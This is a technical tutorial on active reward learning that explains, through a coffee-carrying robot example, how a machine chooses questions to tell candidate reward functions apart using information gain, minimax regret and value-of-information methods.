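# Choosing questions that tell candidate reward functions apart

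## Why the human must be asked, and how an answer is used

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does or says. The machine starts with many reward functions that might describe the person's wishes and uses evidence to narrow them down. In active reward learning, the machine also chooses its evidence, by asking the person questions whose answers would tell the remaining reward functions apart.

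In a simple example, a robot carries coffee from the kitchen door to the sofa, across a room with a rug in the middle and a floor divided into squares. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use a similar room for their illustrations in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The *state* is the square the robot stands on, and an *action* is a move to a neighbouring square. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the straight route over the rug. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. A *reward function* gives each state, action or trajectory a number that measures how good it is.

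Suppose the reward function gives 10 points for reaching the sofa and takes away half a point for each move and 1 point for each rug square crossed. The straight route needs six moves and crosses three rug squares, so it earns 4. The detour needs eight moves and avoids the rug, so it earns 6. A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no policy earns more expected reward under it, so the optimal policy here takes the detour. Without the rug penalty, the straight route earns 7 and the detour still earns 6, so the optimal policy crosses the rug. A robot that does not know whether its owner minds it crossing the rug has two *candidate reward functions*, and they lead to different behaviour.

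Most of the literature also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, with γ a little below 1. The coffee example leaves this out.

### Why watching is not enough

The robot could simply watch its owner carry coffee. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning, and its central difficulty has been known from the start. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named it degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Their condition, in the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows why. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action *a*,

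$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_*a* holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action *a*, and P_π holds the same for the policy. The inverse matrix adds up discounted future rewards. So each line of the condition requires that, in one state, the observed action is worth at least as much as action *a*. These are linear inequalities, and a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. That region always includes R = 0 and every other reward function that gives all states the same reward, because every policy is then optimal, including the one the robot saw.

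Other reward functions in the region are more plausible. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, since it only changes the units, like converting dollars to cents. Adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change it either, provided the task never ends. (In a task that ends when the agent reaches the sofa, a bonus for every step would reward the agent for taking longer.) In Amin and Singh's example, four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the same optimal policy as the same states with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

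A stranger case is potential-based shaping. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, the "potential", and add to each move from *s* to *s′* the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential in the coffee room is minus the distance to the sofa and there is no discounting, the robot gets an extra point for each square it moves closer to the sofa and loses a point for each square it moves away. Points gained and lost on detours cancel, so every route from the door to the sofa collects the same extra total, and the ranking of routes doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change, apart from positive rescaling, may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

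Some features never vary in the training data, and these cause the harm in practice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who is writing a reward function for a flight-shopping program. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop. Because the program never wrongly picks an overnight flight during training, she doesn't think to penalise one, and nothing in the training data shows that she should. With the next set of flights, the program buys the cheap overnight ticket. Uneven human attention produces the same gap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen. The person keeps the knife well clear of the stove but is less consistent about keeping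 it away from people.

### Differences in the formula and differences in behaviour

Some of this ambiguity does not matter. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls two reward functions equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential-based shaping. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies whatever the starting state and however the environment responds to actions, so a question that separates them wastes the person's time.

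Other pairs of reward functions lead to the same behaviour only because of the options that happen to be available. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the machine chooses it and the error goes unnoticed. If A becomes unavailable, the machine chooses C, the user's last choice. Amin and Singh make the same distinction between kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* unidentifiability is the choice of units and zero point, which no experiment can remove and nobody needs to. *Experimental* unidentifiability means that the behaviour seen so far fits reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other settings.

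*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test. Every source of data leaves some set of reward functions undecided, even with unlimited data. That is harmless if all of them lead to the same outcome in the intended use. Most sources pass this test when the learned reward is used to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, but they can fail it in another environment. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, observing behaviour determines only each action's average reward over its possible results. If the odds of those results change, the learned reward can be almost anything in the new environment.

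One way to tell the candidate rewards apart is to watch the person in several settings. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for a common model of slightly random behaviour, sufficiently different environments or two different discount factors allow the reward to be recovered up to a constant. The other way is to ask the person to compare options they would never choose in practice. Alice's behaviour shows only that the $7 nonstop is best. Asking her to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one, both worse than the $7 ticket, shows which of the two she prefers, which the training data could not show.

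### From an answer to a new belief

Most of these methods use the same loop. The machine starts with a set of candidates and a *belief*, which assigns each one a probability. It picks a *query*, a question with a fixed set of possible answers. The person answers, the machine updates the belief, and the loop repeats until the questions run out or the belief is concentrated enough. There can be many candidates. Merker and colleagues, like much of the robotics literature, describe a trajectory by a vector of features (distance to the stove, height above the table) and define the reward as a weighted sum of them. Each possible set of weights is then a candidate, and a sample of weight vectors approximates the belief.

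If people never made mistakes, updating would be a matter of crossing out. For weighted-sum rewards, as Jeon and colleagues point out, the answer to one comparison slices the space of weights with a flat cut and discards everything on one side. A single slip would then eliminate the truth for good. So nearly everyone uses a *response model*, an assumed probability of each answer for each candidate, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model:

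$$P(\text{choose } c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of option *c*, the sum runs over all the options on offer, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost surely. With two options, A and B, only the difference between their rewards matters:

$$P(A \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

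Economists derive the formula for this curve by supposing that each option's value gets a random nudge at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the largest total. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that this gives exactly the same formula if the nudges follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. Jeon and colleagues start instead from a person who settles for "good enough", and derive the formula as the least committal distribution with a given average shortfall from the best option.

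The coffee robot shows the person two routes, A (round the rug) and B (over it), and asks which is better. Under the first candidate, which subtracts a point for each rug square, A is better by 2. Under the second, which has no rug penalty, A is worse by 1. With β = 1, the first candidate gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.88, and the second gives it 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability it gives to the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If both candidates start equally likely and the person says "A", the first candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27), or about 0.77.

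| Candidate | Belief before | Chance of answer "A" | Belief after "A" | Belief after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug squares cost a point each | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| The rug is free | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

"B" would have changed the belief more than "A" does, because someone who minds about the rug rarely says "B", while someone who doesn't mind still says "A" about a quarter of the time. Both routes end at the sofa, so its 10 points cancel out and this question can never show how much the owner wants the coffee.

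Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited error-free comparisons reveal only an ordering, while unlimited Boltzmann-noisy ones (with known β) also reveal how far apart the options are, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. This depends entirely on the noise having the assumed form, and it probably doesn't. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that a fixed β treats every departure from the person's true preferences as uniform random error, when real judgments go wrong in systematic ways, such as anchoring on a first impression. They lower β for answers that a language model flags as probably biased. If the coffee robot repeats its question and hears "A" again, the formula raises the first candidate's probability to 0.91, as though the second answer were independent evidence, even though someone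 who misread the picture the first time will probably misread it again.

### How much a question is worth

Before asking, the machine has to rank the questions it could ask. The commonest score is *information gain*, and it rests on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A belief split equally between two candidates has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain belief has an entropy of 0. Information gain is the entropy of the current belief minus the entropy expected after the answer.

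For the rug question, the belief starts with 1 bit of entropy, which falls to 0.78 bits after "A" or 0.58 bits after "B". The chance of hearing "A" is the average of 0.88 and 0.27, about 0.57, so the expected entropy after the answer is 0.57 × 0.78 + 0.43 × 0.58, or about 0.70 bits. The question is therefore expected to provide about 0.30 bits of information, compared with the full 1 bit if the person were perfectly reliable.

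Mindermann and colleagues compute the same quantity from the other end, as uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward function were known:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big].$$

In the example that is 0.98 − 0.68, again 0.30. This form shows why a machine should not simply ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict. If it asks the owner to choose between two mirror-image routes that are equally good under both candidates, the owner is equally likely to pick either one. The answer is as unpredictable as it can be, but it would be just as unpredictable whichever candidate were true. Both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

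With a large or continuous set of candidates, the machine draws M samples from its belief and, as Merker and colleagues do, scores each query by

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\sum_{w} P(q \mid w)\,\log_2 \frac{M\,P(q \mid w)}{\sum_{w'} P(q \mid w')},$$

where *q* runs over the possible answers and *w* over the sampled weights. The sum needs only the rewards of the options on display, so once the options exist it is cheap.

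The information-gain score depends on the current belief about the reward function. Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations, and a belief fitted to careless demonstrations can be concentrated on the wrong values for the features the teacher neglected. Early questions are then used to correct that mistake. Their method keeps the belief about well-taught features, flattens it for neglected ones and holds irrelevant ones near zero. The score then automatically favours pairs of trajectories that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard starting belief by up to 30.8%, with the advantage appearing when few questions were asked.

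Information gain can give a positive score to a question that separates two formulas even when both lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the two candidates were the rug-averse reward function and the same function doubled. Both have the same optimal policies, but the doubled version predicts "A" with probability 0.98 instead of 0.88. The rug question therefore still scores about 0.03 bits, although the answer wouldn't help decide where the robot should walk. Other selection criteria measure consequences instead, such as the regret the machine still risks or the improvement it can expect in its policy.

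### Three meanings of "without rollouts"

One way to find out whether two candidates lead to different behaviour is to train a policy on each and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, a *rollout* being a run of a policy in the world or in a simulator. They point out that training takes a lot of computation and that the results can mislead, because training may fail on a good reward function and the test environment may never expose the faults of a bad one. A machine choosing questions would have to train a policy for each candidate it wanted to compare, possibly while a person waited. If the rollouts took place in the real world, some of them would use policies trained on badly wrong reward functions.

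"Without rollouts" can mean several things. The most literal is that the machine computes no behaviour at all and works on the reward functions directly, for instance by asking about the reward of a single state. Gleave and colleagues also compare reward functions directly. They remove the shaping from each function and measure how well the remainders correlate across a broad set of transitions. A small distance guarantees that each function's optimal policy is nearly optimal under the other, provided the set covers the transitions those policies make. A large distance doesn't guarantee that the difference matters, because in an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the machine does, all policies are equally good under either function. Finding out whether a difference matters in a particular environment takes planning or some substitute for it.

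Methods that do need behaviour can plan it in a known model of the environment, without acting in the real world, though the computer still has to find a good policy for each reward function it considers. Mindermann and colleagues do this planning in advance for a modest pool of reward functions, so when Alice is asked to choose among members of the pool, the computer does no planning while she answers. A more flexible type of question, in which she sets some of the weights herself, needs fresh computation each time. This took at most a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

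Often nobody has a model of the environment, but the machine can learn one and use it to generate hypothetical behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train a network to predict what follows each action, use it to compose trajectories that never happened, and ask the person to label them. Safety is a large part of the appeal, since a person can label a hypothetical crash without anyone crashing. But the network still needs data to learn from, and in their experiments the data came from random actions in the training environment, which could themselves be unsafe. They suggest safe expert demonstrations as an alternative. The network can also generate trajectories that make no sense, so Reddy and colleagues penalise trajectories that are improbable under the learned model. A penalty that is too low produces questions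 the person cannot understand, and one that is too high rules out the interesting cases.

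## Thresholds on single rewards: the minimax-regret method

The simplest question about a reward function is whether one of its values reaches a given level. Regan and Boutilier (2009) built a method on that question in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process generalizes the coffee room, with a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. The machine has the probability that each action leads to each next state, but only a lower and an upper limit for each reward. It asks "Is *r*(*s*, *a*) at least *b*?", and the answer moves one of the limits to *b*.

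The person sees no routes or policies. The computer plans in its model of the environment, but only to work out which reward to ask about. The method uses answers only to rule out candidates, without maintaining a belief about which of the remaining ones are more probable.

### The question as a gamble

"Is crossing the rug worth at least 0.7?" means little to someone who has never assigned numbers to rewards. Decision theorists avoid this problem with the *standard gamble*. It sets the best available reward to 1 and the worst to 0, a change of units and zero point that is harmless in the never-ending tasks the minimax-regret method assumes. The person then chooses between the state-action pair in question, for certain, and a lottery that gives the best pair with probability 0.7 and the worst pair otherwise. The lottery's expected reward is 0.7, so someone who prefers the certain option values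 it at 0.7 or more.

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) had already used such gambles for one-off decisions. In a sequence of decisions, the same reward can be collected many times or never, depending on the policy.

### Regret in three steps

The first thing to know about a policy is therefore how often it collects each reward. Its *visitation frequency* for a pair is the expected number of times it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted:

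$$f(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\; a_t = a).$$

The policy's value is then the sum of *f*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*) over all state-action pairs, or *f* · *r* for short. Raising *r*(*s*, *a*) by one point raises the value by *f*(*s*, *a*). Since the frequencies also determine the policy, *f* can denote the policy too.

*Regret* is what the machine loses by following *f* when the true reward function is *r* and some other policy *g* would have been best:

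$$\text{Regret}(f, r) = \max_g\; (g \cdot r - f \cdot r).$$

The machine doesn't know *r*, so it takes the worst case over the set 𝓡 of remaining candidates. This is the policy's *maximum regret*:

$$\text{MR}(f) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \text{Regret}(f, r).$$

Finally, it looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad. The maximum regret of that policy is the *minimax regret*:

$$\text{MMR} = \min_f\; \text{MR}(f).$$

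Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game. The machine picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function, along with the best policy for it, to make the machine's loss as large as possible.

This example uses the coffee room again, without discounting, so frequencies are plain counts. The sofa is worth 10 points and each move subtracts half a point. The reward for a rug square now lies between −2 and 0. There is also a third route, which takes ten moves and crosses one balcony square, whose reward lies between −10 and 0.

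| Route | Value if the rug is free | Value if each rug square costs 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, over three rug squares | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Detour round the rug | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Over the balcony | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 | 12 |

If the robot must commit to one route, the detour is best, with a maximum regret of 1. It can do slightly better by going straight with probability 1/6 and taking the detour otherwise. Its expected regret is then 5/6 × 1 if the rug carries no penalty and 1/6 × 5 if each rug square carries a penalty of 2. Both are about 0.83, and no other mixture has a smaller maximum.

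An older criterion, maximin, picks the policy with the best worst-case value. It tends to be too cautious because it gives weight to reward functions under which every policy does badly and a different choice would have gained nothing. Regan and Boutilier also found it much less useful than minimax regret for choosing questions.

### Finding the worst case

There are infinitely many candidates to check, so the computation alternates between two programs. The master program keeps a list of the adversary's moves so far, each a reward function *r*ᵢ with its best policy *g*ᵢ, and finds the policy that does best against that list:

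$$\min_{f,\,\delta}\; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \ge g_i \cdot r_i - f \cdot r_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

A few more linear equations ensure that *f* holds the frequencies of a possible policy. The subproblem then searches all the candidates for the reward function that gives this *f* the largest regret. If that regret exceeds δ, the method adds the new move to the list as another constraint and runs the master program again. Otherwise *f* gives the minimax policy. The loop must end because the worst case always lies at a corner of the set of candidates, which has finitely many corners.

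In the coffee room, suppose the list starts with only the reward that has no rug penalty. The master program picks the straight route, with δ = 0. The subproblem then finds a reward with a penalty of 2 per rug square, under which the straight route has a regret of 5. With both rewards on the list, the master program finds the one-in-six mixture, with δ = 0.83. The subproblem finds no reward that gives this mixture a higher regret, so the computation stops.

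The master program is an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. The subproblem is harder because *g* · *r* multiplies two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables for the action that the adversary's policy takes in each state. Solving this program takes most of the computing time. To save time, they use a linear relaxation, which lets those variables take fractional values. The relaxed program still returns a possible reward function, so the regret computed from it could really occur. But the relaxation can miss a reward function with higher regret, so the computed figure may be too low.

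### Which reward to ask about

Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing the question, both adapted from Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues' (2006) work on one-off decisions. The first is to find the reward with the largest gap between its limits and ask about the midpoint of that gap. The second is to multiply each gap by how often the machine's current policy or the adversary's policy visits that state-action pair, whichever is more, and ask about the midpoint of the gap with the largest product.

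The gap rule picks the balcony, where the gap is 10 points, so the coffee robot asks whether the reward there is at least −5. Either answer leaves the minimax regret at 0.83, because even a balcony reward of 0 would make that route worth only 5, and the detour is always worth 6.

The weighted rule scores the balcony at 10 × 0 = 0 because neither policy goes there. The rug's gap is only 2, but the straight route crosses three rug squares, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 when the adversary's policy goes straight. So the robot asks whether a rug square's reward is at least −1. If the owner says no, the straight route is worth less than 4, so the detour is certainly best and the regret is zero after one question. If the owner says yes, the minimax regret falls to 0.67 and the robot next asks whether the reward is at least −0.5.

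The weighted rule is a rough guide because it doesn't compute how much each question would reduce the regret. Computing that would mean solving a new minimax problem for each of the two possible answers to every question, or 100 problems per round with 50 unknown rewards and one threshold for each. Wang and Boutilier's most successful rule for one-off decisions did make this kind of calculation, and value-of-information methods make a similar one using average instead of worst-case losses.

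The stopping rule needs hardly any extra computation because each round already computes the minimax regret. Once the regret drops below a tolerance chosen in advance, the machine stops asking questions and uses the minimax policy. If every answer was correct and the computation was exact, this policy is within that tolerance of optimal whichever candidate is the true reward function.

### What the experiments found

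The first test used 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A program answered in place of the person, using a hidden true reward function. With the weighted rule, the minimax regret reached zero in under 100 questions on average, fewer than two per reward. The gaps between the limits still averaged 67.8% of their original length, compared with 15.6% under the gap rule. One question halves a gap, so an average of 67.8% implies that at least roughly a third of the rewards were never asked about.

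The second test was a server-allocation problem, in which a controller divides computing resources among applications as demand changes. Working out the value of an allocation can take a lot of computation, so it helps to avoid unnecessary questions even when no person has to answer them. The method asked about roughly 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

This remaining uncertainty is a good result, because a wide gap does no harm if no value inside it changes which policy is best. Sensible policies never visit some pairs, such as the balcony. Other pairs lie on a route so clearly better than the rest that raising or lowering their reward by a point wouldn't change the best policy. The gap rule's questions revealed much more about the reward functions, but much of that information didn't affect which policy to choose.

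The result depends on the environment in which the machine planned. If the owner puts a bookcase across the detour, the robot has to choose between the rug and the balcony, and the 10-point gap matters. Because the machine still has the limits, it can recompute the minimax regret for the rearranged room before it acts, find that it is above the tolerance, and start asking again. With only a single best guess at the reward function, it couldn't detect this problem.

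### Larger problems

Computing minimax regret is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known exact method can rise steeply as problems grow. The 2009 program also scaled poorly in practice. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, sped up the subproblem by listing in advance the policies the adversary might choose. The adversary's policy must be optimal for some candidate reward function, since otherwise the adversary could increase the regret by switching to a better policy. Regan and Boutilier call such policies nondominated. With the list, the subproblem becomes one small linear program per policy, with no yes-or-no variables. On tiny problems of 3 to 7 states, this took about a tenth of the time.

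The length of the list depends much more on the number of separate reward parameters than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average only from about 3 policies to 11. Adding reward parameters to a 64-state problem had a far larger effect:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies, on average | Time to find them all |
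|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A separate reward for every state and action is therefore the hardest case. Practical reward functions usually have more structure. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops questions for rewards that are sums of simpler parts.

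A partial list of policies can be enough. With 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the minimax regret within 2% of the exact figure, and each computation took under half a second. Building the list took almost two hours, but this can be done before the questioning starts. A partial list may omit the adversary's best reply, however, which makes the worst case look better than it is. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, correct the stopping rule by calculating an upper limit on this error and adding it to the regret before comparing the total with the tolerance. Their program also updates the list during the questioning. Each answer rules out some reward functions and makes some policies irrelevant, so the program drops those policies and adds others while waiting for the next answer.

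One test of the method used a system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing hands. The system has to weigh finishing the task against delay, intrusive prompts and calling a caregiver. In practice a caregiver would answer the questions, but the test used simulated answers. The problem had 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 reward parameters. The version tested weighted the gaps by the machine's own policy alone. The guaranteed limit on regret fell to 20% of its starting value after about 12 questions, and the program found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list, it needed almost 35 questions to reach 20% and then stalled at around 18%.

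### Answers that people would really give

The guarantee assumes that every answer is correct. Someone who gets one answer in fifty wrong has about a 70% chance of making at least one error in sixty answers. The machine can't detect an error from later answers, because each new question falls inside the gap that earlier answers left, where any answer is consistent with them. An error on a question close to the true value does little damage because it excludes that value by only a small margin, but an early error, made while the gaps are wide, can exclude it by a large one.

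The standard gamble introduces systematic errors because people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) works out how this affects the method. Under the usual formula for the distortion, people treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%. Suppose an outcome is worth 0.8 to someone, and the machine offers a 90% chance of the best outcome instead. The person should take the gamble, but it seems worth only about 0.71, so they keep the certain outcome. The machine then infers that the outcome is worth more than 0.9, which rules out the true value.

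Hines and Larson simulated such people making a one-off choice between two gambles. The actual regret exceeded the "guaranteed" maximum in about 31% of runs, and in 4% it did so by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They deliberately chose probabilities near 0 and 1, where the distortion is greatest, so these figures don't estimate how often the guarantee would fail in ordinary use. Their replacement method first measures the distortion, which took about 14 extra questions on average, and then asks the person to name an outcome that makes two gambles equally attractive. This works for money, because there is always an amount between two others, but a robot's world often has no intermediate state for the person to name.

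Asking for the number directly avoids the distortion but brings back the original difficulty. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* makes this objection to threshold questions and improves on an alternative from *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013). In that alternative, the algorithm is given the order of the rewards but not their sizes, and it asks the person to compare bundles, for instance whether one small and one large reward together are as good as two medium ones. Bundles this simple are easier to compare, but the algorithm builds its bundles from discounted, expected counts, so many will contain fractions of a reward. It also treats the person's answers as exact.

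People may also include later rewards in their answer when the question is only about the immediate reward, *r*(*s*, *a*). For example, an owner who hates footprints on the rug may say that stepping onto it is worth at least −1 because the coffee will arrive sooner. The machine then treats the penalty for stepping on the rug as small, and it counts the benefit of the earlier coffee again when it plans the route.

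Boutilier returned to these problems a decade later in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019). A thermostat asks for the difference in immediate reward between two states, such as how much money the user would need to save on electricity to accept one degree more for an hour. These differences are enough to find the optimal policy, and the user doesn't have to think about what happens later. The model allows for noisy answers, with less noise when the states resemble ones the user has recently experienced. The thermostat maintains a probability distribution over the rewards and asks a question only when the expected improvement in its policy outweighs the burden on the user.

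In simulations of 1,000 hours with real weather data, the thermostat asked about 180 questions and earned an average of $892 after subtracting the cost of asking. It earned $664 when it asked a question every hour, and a controller that knew the user's preferences from the start earned $1,248. Allowing for wrong answers gives up the worst-case guarantee, because no answer then rules out a reward function for certain. The machine can aim for a good result on average but can't put a firm limit on the loss.

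## Choices between policies: the value-of-information method

Regan and Boutilier's method guards against the worst remaining candidate, however improbable. A robot that has a belief over the candidates can instead work out how much reward an answer would add on average, which decision theorists call the *value of information*. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, used it to choose questions for a robot that may ask its operator only one question, with *k* possible answers, before it acts. They assume that the list of candidates is finite, that the robot can plan in a model of the environment, and that the operator always answers correctly.

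In this small example, three candidates are equally likely and the robot has four policies to choose from:

| True reward function | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Candidate 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Candidate 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If the robot can't ask anything, it should follow D, which has the highest average. It can find this policy without a table by averaging the candidate reward functions and planning once with the result. This works because a policy's value is *f* · *r*, its visitation frequencies times the rewards, so its average value over the candidates equals its value under the average reward function.

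### What an answer is worth

After each answer *j*, the robot updates its belief and follows whichever policy π is now best. The *expected posterior utility* (EPU) of a question *q* is the value it can expect from doing so:

$$\text{EPU}(q) = \sum_j P(j)\,\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi_r \mid j\big].$$

Here *V* is the value of policy π when the true reward function is *r*. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the improvement over acting without an answer:

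$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \text{EPU}(q) - \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi_r\big].$$

Suppose the robot asks whether the operator prefers D or C. If the operator's reward function is candidate 3, the operator says "C", and the robot follows C and earns 9. Under the other two candidates, the operator says "D". Candidates 1 and 2 are then equally likely, so the robot follows D, which earns 6 on average, compared with 4.5 for A or B. The EPU is 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 6 = 7, and the question is worth 7 − 4 = 3.

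A question that singled out candidate 1 would be worth only 2, as would one that singled out candidate 2, although all three splits have the same information gain, 0.92 bits. The robot has a good compromise between candidates 1 and 2, so it has less need to tell them apart.

The value of information is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer. But to find the best question directly, the robot must replan for every possible answer to every possible question.

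### Why a choice between policies is enough

The shortcut came from research on recommender systems. An online shop that shows a customer *k* products may want to include something the customer will like, or it may want to learn about the customer's taste from what they choose. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that the same set is best for both purposes.

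In the robot's case, the products are policies. The *expected utility of selection* (EUS) is the value the robot can expect if it has to follow the policy the operator picks:

$$\text{EUS}(q) = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_{\pi \in q} V^\pi_r.$$

EUS is easier to compute than EPU because the maximum covers only the *k* policies in the question, and the robot doesn't have to replan after each answer. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that a set of *k* policies with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU, and that the two values are then equal.

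The proof shows that any question with *k* possible answers can be replaced by a choice between *k* policies without making it less valuable. These are the policies the robot would follow after each answer to the original question. Whatever the true reward function is, the operator picks the best of them, which is at least as good as the one the robot would have followed after the operator's original answer. The new question's EUS is therefore at least as high as the original question's EPU. The new question's EPU is at least as high as its own EUS, because the robot can always follow the operator's choice and may know of a better policy.

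For example, the robot could offer A or C to an operator who says "A" when the two are equally good. The operator would answer "A" if candidate 1 or 2 were correct, and the robot would then follow D. The swap replaces A with D, which raises the EUS from 6 to 7 and leaves the EPU at 7.

The argument works for any old question with *k* answers, such as a threshold on a single reward or a comparison of two trajectories. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) used this in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* to prove that at least one of the best *k*-answer questions is always a choice between *k* of the decisions open to the machine, which for a robot are policies.

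The policies only need to be ones the robot could follow, so the value of information depends closely on the environment. Asking Alice, the flight shopper, to compare two tickets that are both worse than the $7 nonstop has no value for today's purchase. The question has value only if the program also plans for flight choices it may face later.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) showed in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* that the result still holds for sets of at most *k* options if people pick each wrong option with the same small probability. Under the Boltzmann model, however, asking about the best recommendation set can be slightly worse than asking the best question. With two options, the difference is at most about 0.28/β, because the most likely mistakes lose the least value. At β = 1 that is 0.28 points, which is small compared with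 the 3 points gained in the example.

The limit is of little use when people are very unreliable relative to the stakes. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, where values lie between 0 and 1 and β is again 1, the best pair to recommend has a value of information of 0.005, compared with 0.020 for the best question.

### Building the question one policy at a time

Even with the simpler score, there are too many sets of policies to check them all. A greedy method starts with the policy that is best under the current belief, then keeps adding whichever policy raises the EUS most. In the example, it starts with D, for an EUS of 4. Adding A or B would raise this to 5, and adding C would raise it to 7, so the method adds C.

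D is not optimal for any single candidate. If the robot drew its options only from the candidates' optimal policies (A, B and C), no pair would have an EUS above 6. But D is optimal for the average of candidates 1 and 2, where D is worth 6 and A and B are worth 4.5 each.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, each policy in a set with the highest EUS is optimal for the average of the candidates under which the operator would pick that policy. If another policy did better on that average, replacing the first policy with it would raise the EUS.

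The greedy method works well because EUS has diminishing returns: a new policy adds no more to a long list than it would have added to a shorter one. If no values are negative, this guarantees that the greedy question's EUS and EPU are at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best possible. The fraction is 0.75 for *k* = 2 and 0.70 for *k* = 3, and it falls towards 0.63 as *k* grows.

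The guarantee applies to the total value, including what the robot can earn without asking. In the example, the best total is 7, so the guarantee is 5.25, only 1.25 more than the 4 the robot can earn without a question. For two-answer questions, diminishing returns also guarantee at least half of the best possible *improvement*. Adding both policies from the best pair to the starting policy would produce at least that improvement, so the more useful of the two must provide at least half of it.

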